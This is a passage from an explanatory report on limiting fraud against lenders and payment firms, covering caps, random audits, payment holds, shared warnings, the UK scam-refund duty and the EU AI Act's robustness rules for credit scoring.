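A lender can cap the number of loans it makes to one phone, bank account or address, but this achieves little if the attacker can get new ones cheaply. If the lender allows two loans per phone and a used phone costs $100, an attacker needs 3,000 phones to take out 6,000 loans. That adds $300,000 to their costs, which barely affects a profit of $57 million. Identity checks based on phone numbers are even weaker, since a fake Google account with its own number cost only about 15 cents in the study mentioned earlier.

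A cap works better when it applies to the detail that causes the model's error. If the model approves false applications because of a certain employment record, the attacker can freely change the name and phone number but risks a refusal by changing the employer. A cap of 20 loans a day per employer would slow the attack until the attacker found other employers that worked. The lender can cap every detail that strongly affects the score, so it doesn't need to know which one the attacker relies on.

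The card-guessing experiment suggests that limits on guesses work better when the payment network counts them than when each shop does, since the researchers got around the limits at individual shops but not Mastercard's network-wide count.

Caps also affect honest people who have something in common, such as a family sharing one phone or the staff of a factory that has just cut their hours. Suppose 2% of the large lender's 990,000 honest applicants hit a cap each year. Refusing them all would cost $9.9 million a year, at $500 each. The cap saves $54 million per attack, but if an attack comes once in ten years, that averages $5.4 million a year, less than the refusals cost. Having staff check each of these applicants for $20 would cost about $400,000 a year, so the lender should check applicants who hit the cap instead of refusing them automatically.

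### Finding the error sooner

Suppose the lender approves about 2,600 applications a day and audits 20 of them at random, using evidence that didn't come from the applicant. If a is the share of approved loans that it audits, an attacker obtains on average

1 / a

loans before an audit reaches one of them. Here that is 130 loans, or $1.3 million. An attacker who takes two loans a day instead of 20 lasts longer but gets about the same number in total. Random audits therefore work against a patient attacker who stays under every cap.

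The calculation assumes that auditors always recognize the fraud and that the lender then blocks every similar application at once. If auditors recognize one false loan in four, the attacker gets 520 loans. At $100 per audit, the programme costs $730,000 a year. Doubling the programme would save another $650,000 per attack, so it would be worth the money only if attacks came more than about once a year.

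Audits can also help estimate how much fraud goes unreported, though less precisely. The lender misses about 500 frauds in an ordinary year, and 7,300 audits would find about four of them. Finding four is consistent with a true total of about 140 to 1,300, so the lender could rule out many thousands of missed frauds but would learn little else. It could find more fraud by auditing applications that only just passed, but it should keep auditing low scores too, because a reusable error may produce a very low score.

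Victims can reveal errors that audits miss, but only if they report them. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned, cites a survey in which only half of the people tricked into making a payment sought a refund. It also cites a claims company's cases, which suggest that investment scams may take up to 18 months on average to be reported, too late for a bank to fix the error quickly.

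A lender can also suspend lending automatically when the number of applications jumps. Losses on loans appear too late to be a useful trigger. The large lender's daily total of about 2,740 applications varies by around 50 through chance. An extra 200 a day would stand out, but an extra 20 would not, unless they all came from a town that normally has three. A limit on farm loans in downtown Chicago would probably have stopped most of the 938 pandemic loans there.

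Stopping all lending for a day would turn away about 2,700 honest applicants and could cost $1.35 million. A rival could also trigger the suspension by submitting suspicious applications. Suspending only the applications that resemble one another reduces both problems.

### Reducing the gain from each use

Once a fraudulent payment has gone out, banks rarely get much of it back. Frontier Economics found that UK banks recovered 16% of the value of refundable scam claims, and recovered nothing in 72% of them. Delaying a payment before it goes out is therefore more useful than trying to recover the money later.

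UK banks must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to wait up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. Linklaters' *UK plans to slow down payments where fraud is suspected* (2024) says the draft rules required banks to tell customers why a payment was delayed and to cover any resulting interest or charges. That gives banks some reason not to delay payments carelessly.

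The industry was less enthusiastic. In Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry*, Alex Reddish of Tribe Payments warns of unintended consequences and predicts that consumers will lose out most. A house purchase could fall through, for example, if a bank held the deposit.

There is little direct evidence on how much fraud these holds prevent. One payment firm told Frontier Economics that its losses came in about 50% below forecast after it introduced holds for risky payments. But the firm had made the forecast itself, and it added new detection models and customer warnings at the same time as the holds.

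A hold helps most if the bank uses the time to persuade the customer that they are being scammed, which bank staff call "breaking the spell". But a scammer can prepare the victim for the bank's call, and someone who has trusted a fake investment adviser for months may not change their mind in three days.

Lenders can also hold loans before paying them out. By the formula for benefit payments, a three-day hold on every loan would reduce the $2 million loss to $1.4 million, but honest borrowers would have to wait too.

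Limiting the size of first loans avoids that delay. With a $2,000 limit, the attacker's $500 cost per loan is a quarter of the gain instead of a twentieth. The attacker may repay a few small loans to qualify for a large one, as in synthetic identity fraud. Honest borrowers who need $10,000 at once will go elsewhere.

Scammers who target bank customers seem to adapt to controls on large payments in a similar way. The number of scam payments in the UK rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in lower-value scams, and Frontier Economics found some evidence of victims making several small payments instead of one large one. Mondaq's *PSD3 And PSR* describes new EU payment rules that will require providers to let customers set their own transaction limits. But a scammer who has a customer's trust could ask them to raise the limit.

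### Making errors harder to find

The evidence that secrecy and retraining limit the damage is mixed. In the *JevBreak* experiments, attackers still often succeeded when they couldn't see a model's probabilities, and a new version of one model still made many of the old errors. A lender that retrains its model should therefore keep a record of every past attack and test each new version against all of them.

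Random checks make a successful probe less informative. Suppose the lender picks 10% of approved applications at random and, before paying out the loan, phones the employer on a number it has found independently. The attacker can no longer infer from one accepted application that the next copy is safe. On average, the attacker gets nine loans before a call exposes the fraud. If the lender instead phoned only the employers of applicants with new phone numbers, the attacker could learn to use an old number.

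At $20 per call, this would cost the lender about $1.9 million a year, far more than the audits, but it stops the attack much earlier.

Randomizing the decision itself is a worse idea. If a borderline loan application has a 20% chance of approval each time it is submitted, an attacker who submits five copies has a 67% chance of getting at least one approved. Two honest people with identical applications could also get different answers, which would be hard to justify to the one who was refused.

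### Sharing warnings between institutions

If five lenders have the same error and each runs the audits described above, the attacker gets about 130 loans from each, or 650 in total. If the first lender to find the fraud immediately warns the others, the attacker gets about 130 altogether. The warning cuts the loss from $6.5 million to $1.3 million without any extra audits.

Legal 500 reports that the EU will require payment providers to join arrangements for exchanging specified information when they have objective grounds to suspect fraud. The main model is an industry scheme called the Fraud Information Distribution Arrangement, according to The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026).

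UK firms told Frontier Economics that voluntary sharing has been slow because it is worth little until most firms take part, it costs small firms more relative to what they gain, and efforts to make it compulsory have stalled.

Banks reduce people's privacy when they share unproven suspicions about them. Sharing only the number of the account that received the money would reveal less than sharing a customer's payment history, but it would also help less against criminals who keep opening new accounts.

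A mistake can also spread when banks share their flags. Suppose each of five banks has a million customers and wrongly flags one in 1,000. If the banks don't share flags, those 5,000 people can still use the other four banks. If every bank automatically refuses anyone another has flagged, all 5,000 lose access to all five.

Copied flags can also look like independent evidence, like the reports from one person's five accounts in the earlier example. Each flag should therefore carry its origin and an expiry date, and any correction should reach every bank that received the flag. The EU text partly addresses this danger by requiring providers to assess shared information before using it in decisions about a customer relationship.

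### Making banks refund tricked customers

Banks have more reason to adopt these safeguards if they have to cover the losses from fraud. Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers who are tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half of the refund.

In the earlier bank transfer example, the threshold was about 2% for a bank that refunded the whole loss. It rises to 20 / 520, or about 4%, for a sending firm that bears half of the loss, so splitting the loss somewhat weakens that firm's incentive to stop fraud. But it also gives receiving firms, which generally paid nothing before, a reason to look for money mules among their own customers.

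Frontier Economics compared the first year of the duty with the period before it.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scam losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | About 39,600 | About 34,700 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Yearly losses from scam payments sent abroad, which the duty doesn't cover | £21 million (2023) | £60 million (2025) |

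After adjusting for the season, it estimates that the value of scams fell by 21%, or £73 million a year. It dates each scam by when the customer made the payment, whereas UK Finance, whose figures rose in 2025, uses the date the bank closed the case. The estimate includes only scams that victims reported within six months, so it provides little evidence about long-running investment scams.

The duty applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The best evidence that it caused the fall is that firms with more to lose improved more. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their total transfers cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. However, unusually high rates tend to fall anyway, and firms with weak controls had the most room to improve.

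Firms spent an estimated £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration, so the measured benefit exceeds the cost by £17–29 million. Two further effects make the result less clear. Scams that victims have yet to report might add £18 million to the benefit. If the duty also caused the whole £39 million rise in scam payments sent abroad, the net result after both effects would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the duty was probably worthwhile, because scams would otherwise have grown.

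Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about firms' duty to refund, which is a reason to doubt some people's fear that refunds would make customers careless. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) also reports that firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months. That is weak evidence, since firms told Frontier Economics that it is hard to reject claims on this ground even when they think a customer was careless.

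The regulator also reports that victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money they lost, on claims that qualify. The 65% in the table also includes payments that the duty doesn't cover, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges. Refunds range from 21% to 94% of losses depending on the firm, although differences in record-keeping explain some of that gap.

The rules may change again. The regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026. At the end of the year, the Payment Systems Regulator also plans to publish data showing which online platforms fraudsters use to find victims.

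The EU's refund right will be much narrower. According to The Paypers, it will cover consumers deceived by someone posing as their own bank or payment provider, but not investment scams, romance scams or scams by people posing as police officers. The customer must promptly report the fraud to both the provider and the police, which should also help providers detect fraud sooner. An online platform that ignores a warning about fraudulent content may have to compensate the provider for the refund.

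A committee of the European Parliament approved the regulation by 45 votes to two. If it is published in early 2027, the refund right would take effect between November 2028 and January 2029. Providers on both sides of a payment will also have to monitor transactions in real time. Karl Illing, a consultant quoted in The Paypers' webinar report, warns that a firm could meet the legal requirements without addressing the fraud it faces.

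### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on AI uses it classes as high-risk, including credit scoring. These systems must be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Systems that keep learning must also be built to limit the risk that their biased outputs distort later decisions, as can happen when a lender trains a new model on its past refusals.

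The article sets no maximum error rate. Providers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions, but accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify shortcomings in these provisions and want to bring the law's terms closer to those used in machine-learning research.

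These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026). Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. A private lender could therefore keep using an old, vulnerable model without meeting these duties, and might hesitate to redesign it after an attack.

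The act also leaves fraud detection out of the high-risk credit category. According to McCann FitzGerald, the European Commission's draft guidelines limit this exception to systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud. The lender's fraud model in the example would probably qualify, so the robustness duty would not apply to the model that the attacker has to fool. The duty would still cover a model that estimates whether honest borrowers can repay.

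This exception doesn't cover anti-money-laundering tools, but Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services* says they usually fall outside the high-risk category, unless they also help assess credit.

Public benefits get different treatment. The European Commission gives a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as an example of a high-risk system, even though a case handler makes the final decision. A flag can delay or suspend money that someone needs to live on. Since a flag on a loan or a bank account can do the same, the difference in treatment is hard to defend from the applicant's point of view.

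### Who pays for the extra checks

Frontier Economics found that the UK's extra payment checks fall mainly on riskier payments and customers, including transfers abroad, cryptocurrency purchases and people who may be vulnerable. Use of the UK's main instant transfer system kept growing, but the system is so large that this could happen even if banks repeatedly blocked a small group of honest customers. Some firms worry that providers will stop serving riskier customers altogether.

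Document checks can shut people out completely. Suppose the lender demands a passport and a recent utility bill, and 3% of honest applicants can't provide both. It would turn away 29,700 people a year and lose about $14.9 million in profit and goodwill. Recent migrants, young adults living with their parents and people without a fixed address would be turned away more often, because they are less likely to have the papers. The check might also fail to stop a fraudster with a stolen identity and a good forgery.

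The lender could instead accept other evidence, such as an employer's letter that it verifies independently, or offer these applicants a first loan of $500. An attacker who exploited that offer 20 times a day for 10 days would cost the lender $100,000. Honest applicants could build up a record and borrow more later, but those who needed more than $500 immediately would still have to apply elsewhere.
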